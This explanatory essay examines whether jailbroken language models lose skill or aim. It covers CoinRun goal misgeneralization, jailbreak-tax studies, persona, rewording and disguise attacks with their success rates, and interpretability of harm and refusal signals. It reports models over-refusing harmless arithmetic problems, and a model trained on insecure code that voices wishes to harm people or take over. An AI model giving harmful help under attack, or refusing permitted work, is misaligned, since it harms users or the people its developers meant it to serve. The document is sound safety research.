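A model that gives a wrong answer under attack may have tried to solve the problem and failed, or it may have been doing something else, such as playing the part of a bad mathematician. *2-D Robustness*, a short forum post about trained systems in unfamiliar situations, suggests splitting robustness into two axes, one for whether the system stays capable and one for whether it keeps the intended aim. More robustness is not always better on two axes, as it is on a single scale, because a system that has learned the wrong aim may do less damage if a new situation confuses it than if it stays competent.

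### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments to show a competent failure of this kind, using simple video games. In one game, CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents still got through the levels skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end. Moving right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, and moving right was apparently easier to learn.

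Langosco and colleagues counted it as a capability failure if an agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralization if it missed the coin but reached the end. They also gave a formal definition. Let $\tau$ be the record of what an agent did in a level. Let $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ be the probability of that record if the agent was pursuing some goal, averaged over the goals it might have, and let $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ be its probability if the agent was following some routine without a goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new situation and, on average,

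$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

The agent's behaviour then looks purposeful, but the purpose is the wrong one.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels prevented most of these failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to seek them anywhere. The original agents had therefore failed because their training examples had a gap, not because coins are hard to aim for. The same may be true of Yong and Bach's models, which needed only about 50 safety examples to keep refusing undisguised harmful requests. In the coin experiments, though, the researchers already knew that the coin's position was the problem. Developers who don't know which accidental pattern a model has learned can't easily tell which examples to add.

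### Placing the failures

The table sorts some failures by whether the system kept its skill and its aim.

| | Aim kept | Aim lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Skill kept** | A model gives dangerous information because of a lie it couldn't check | A model recognizes that a request is harmful and gives useful help |
| **Skill lost** | KataGo loses to the ring attack; a model makes a slip in a sum | A model agrees to a harmful request but gets the answer wrong |

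Behaviour alone doesn't always show whether a system failed in skill or in aim. If we assumed that KataGo always plays as well as possible, we would have to conclude that it was aiming to lose its ring of stones. Commenters on *2-D Robustness* discuss how almost any mistake can look like success at some peculiar goal. One of them replies that people usually have other evidence, and can get more by training a system further or prompting it differently. KataGo rated its lost positions as almost certain wins, and more search sometimes let it find a winning move. A program aiming to lose would not have used the extra search to save its stones.

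When an attacked model gets a sum wrong, that is usually a loss of skill too, unless the model changed a right answer because the attacker told it to, as in OpenAI's tests of o1.

Deception can also be classified in more than one way. Suppose a user falsely claims to be a hospital pharmacist and asks at what dose a drug becomes dangerous, and the model answers. If the claim is plausible and the model can't check it, a sensible and well-meaning person might also have answered. If the claim would fool hardly anyone, the model has shown poor judgement of what people tell it, which is a lack of skill, more like KataGo's blind spot than like bad intentions.

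### How much skill survives a jailbreak

Andréoletti classifies jailbreaks as goal misgeneralization, which requires the model to stay capable while it breaks the rule. Whether it stays capable is hard to check with real harmful requests, because judging whether a weapon design would work takes expertise, and testers rarely have a version of the model without refusal training for comparison.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems, and later some competition mathematics. They produced the refusals in three ways:

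- a standing instruction not to answer questions on the topic;
- further training on questions paired with refusals;
- rewording mathematics problems to mention crimes or weapons, so that a model's existing safety training would make it refuse.

With the standing instruction, Llama 3.1 70B refused over 99% of the mathematics problems. The researchers then attacked the refusals and checked the answers. If $B$ is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse, and $J$ is its accuracy on the questions it answered under attack, the *jailbreak tax* is

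$$\frac{B-J}{B},$$

the share of its original accuracy that the attack destroyed.

Cancelling the instruction to refuse, or training the refusals away, lowered accuracy little or not at all, so learning to refuse had not damaged the skill. An attack that relied on examples also lowered accuracy only a little, though it succeeded less than 20% of the time on the biology questions. Attacks that heavily rewrote the instructions lowered it much more. Under one of them, Llama 3.1 70B lost 91% of its accuracy on grade-school mathematics, which would take it from 94% to about 8%. The largest loss in the study was 92%.

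Some of this loss may have occurred because the rewriting spoiled the questions. But another attack caused a loss of more than 40% on the hardest competition problems, even though its rewriting model was told to preserve the question's essential information. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused because of its own safety training, lost at most 26%, although two of the attacks got past its refusals more than 99% of the time.

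Newer models lose much less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to biology questions that the models would normally answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could think for as long as possible. The strongest attack reduced Opus's accuracy by just 2%. In a separate test on 25 harmful requests, that attack got past Anthropic's filters at least 92% of the time.

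Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from capability when they compared Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. The kinds of attack may explain the difference. Most of Zhu and colleagues' attacks disguised the text reversibly, so a more capable model could recover the whole question. Opus 4.5 could read several disguises that Haiku 4.5 could not. But when an attack uses a model to rewrite the question and that model leaves information out, even a more capable target cannot recover it.

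Jailbreaks impaired reasoning more than recall. Averaged over the models, performance fell by 21.8% on the test that required the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that required the least. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, some of the jailbreaks lowered the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. A jailbroken model may therefore answer single questions almost as well as usual but do much worse on a long project.

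In the strongest models, skill mostly survives a jailbreak. This is weak evidence that skill is more robust than alignment, because attackers have little use for a jailbreak that produces nonsense and tend to keep and share the ones that leave the model competent. Similarly, an attack that makes a model fail at arithmetic might leave its refusals intact, but that wouldn't show that alignment generalizes further than skill.

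The results for Claude 3.5 Haiku look a little like the matched test of skill and refusals, since the same attacks removed nearly all of the refusals but at most about a quarter of the accuracy. But the attackers were trying only to break the refusals, so the loss of accuracy was accidental. An attacker who wanted wrong answers might have caused a much larger loss.

### Four readings of a jailbreak

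When a jailbroken model gives competent help, there are at least four explanations. Its values may be bad or too weak to control what it does. It may mean well but believe something false about the user or the request. It may be playing a character who would help. Or it may be carrying out the user's instructions, in which case the harmful aim is the user's and the answer is not evidence of the model's own aims.

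| Reading | Does the model recognize the harm first? | What would support the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Broken values | Yes | It helps in its usual character while knowing the facts |
| Deception | No | It stops once someone corrects the false belief |
| Another character | Perhaps | It stops once it returns to its usual character |
| Misuse | Perhaps | It does harm only when someone asks for it |

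#### What the model recognizes

*HARC* compared the internal signals for harmfulness and refusal under different kinds of attack, mainly in two small open models. When an attack gave the model a character to play, the harmfulness signal stayed strong but the refusal signal weakened. When an attack reworded the request, the model no longer represented it as harmful. Disguising the text weakened both signals. Deception could therefore explain why the attacks that reworded or disguised the request worked, but not why the ones that assigned a character did.

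However, persuasion doesn't always hide the harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* used a model's own harmfulness signal as a detector. On persuasive jailbreaks of a Qwen2 model, the detector correctly classified 75% of requests, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model built to filter harmful text. In most of these cases, the attacked model had apparently represented the request as harmful and complied anyway.

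*HARC* found that even where the harmfulness signal was weak at first, it came back while the model was writing its answer. Someone tricked into helping would be expected to stop on realizing what was happening, but the models did not, which counts against deception as a full explanation. However, *HARC* derived this later signal by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so it may partly reflect the subject of the text instead of a judgement that the model should not be writing it. The signals also do not fully predict behaviour. In the attacks that reworded requests, the model complied even though the refusal signal was active before the answer began.

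The models that Yong and Bach studied sometimes reasoned their way into complying with a request. In more than 85% of those cases, they had correctly noted that the request was harmful or illegal. Nobody had lied to these models or given them a character to play, so they come closest to the broken-values reading. But their excuses weakened the harmfulness signal, so they may have acted on false beliefs that their own reasoning produced.

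If models recognize harm but fail to act on it, training that connects recognition to refusal should help. *HARC* trained models so that the harmfulness and refusal signals rose together on harmful requests, both before and during the answer. In both main models, the average success rate of attacks fell to less than a quarter of its original level. This supports the idea that the missing connection was a large part of the problem, but the training also included ordinary examples of refusals, which may account for some of the improvement. Soares and Millidge disagree about whether judgement controls behaviour. In these models it did so only loosely, and fairly light training tightened the control.

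#### Which character is answering

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model first learns to imitate many people and fictional characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, the model's aims are mostly the assistant's aims, and a jailbreak can succeed by getting a different character to answer.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested part of this theory. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and found an internal direction that measures how far a model has moved from its usual assistant character. Jailbreaks that assigned a character produced harmful answers 65.3–88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same kinds of question asked without the jailbreak. The researchers then kept two of the models within their normal range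 along this direction. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, and scores for mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence did not drop.

This roughly fits the character reading, since restoring the usual character restored much of the good behaviour, though around 40% of the harmful answers remained. Distance from the assistant explains only part of the harm, because angel and demon characters are about equally far from it but the demon gives more harmful answers. Models also drifted from the assistant without any attack, especially in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users.

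The character reading doesn't cover every jailbreak. Some attacks add strings of apparent nonsense, and Marks and colleagues doubt that these make the model think the assistant is a more compliant character. They suggest that the model is still trying to portray the assistant but does so badly because the string exploits a fault in the model. If they are right, such a jailbreak is in one sense a failure of skill, because the model fails to portray a well-behaved character. They offer this explanation as a hypothesis and say they don't know how much of a model's behaviour their theory explains.

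Andréoletti can accept most of this, since it fits the narrower claim that developers struggle to make the usual character dominate.

#### Whose aim the answer serves

The case for the misuse reading draws on experiments that Marks and colleagues describe. Training a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests can lead it to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. The model doesn't change in this way if the requests explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that writing bad code unasked suggests malice, while writing it on request is a sign of following instructions. A jailbroken answer is also one that a user asked for, so it is weak evidence of any wish to cause harm.

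The jailbreak-tax experiments support the same conclusion. Nikolić and colleagues got models to break rules against answering grade-school mathematics problems, and a model needs no bad values to do arithmetic. Defeating a refusal therefore can't by itself show what a model cares about. A rule that fits with a model's other values might still be harder to break than an arbitrary ban on mathematics.

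Under the misuse reading, the model isn't malicious, but it still broke the developer's rule. That failure of alignment is less alarming than seeking to do harm. To find out whether a model seeks to do harm, testers would have to give it chances to cause harm that nobody had requested, which a jailbreak test doesn't do.

### Refusals that reach too far

A model can also fail by refusing something harmless. Nikolić and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite school mathematics problems as stories about subjects such as drug trafficking, without changing the arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the rewritten problems. The answers were only totals and differences, so solving them would not have helped anyone commit a crime.

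That figure is far higher than the model's ordinary rate of mistaken refusals because the researchers tried up to five sensitive topics for each problem until the model refused, so it is something like a worst-case score for helpfulness. This short search stopped the model from doing sums it could do easily, without reducing its mathematical skill. Claude Opus 4.6's refusals of the scrambled problems that Golikov and colleagues gave it are another example of a model failing without losing skill, unless the refusals came from separate safety filters.

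Counting jailbreaks misses these failures. Suppose one model gives in to 10 of 100 attacks and refuses 1 of 100 unusual but harmless requests. Another gives in to 2 of the attacks but refuses 50 of the harmless requests. The second model looks five times as safe by jailbreak count, even though it refused 50 requests that its developers wanted it to answer.

Mistaken refusals may have the same cause as some jailbreaks. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that when models refused harmless requests, their internal signals at the point where they represent harm often resembled those for other harmless requests. In those cases, the models had correctly classified the request as harmless but refused anyway, which is the opposite of classifying a request as harmful and complying. A model that has learned to refuse whatever sounds dangerous will refuse an arithmetic problem about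 bombs and answer a harmful request phrased in innocent language, just as the CoinRun agent reached the coin only when the coin happened to be on the right.

*HARC*'s training reduced both jailbreaks and mistaken refusals, which would be impossible if attackers and cautious developers were only moving a refusal threshold. This suggests that the training made refusals depend more on whether a request was harmful and less on how it sounded.
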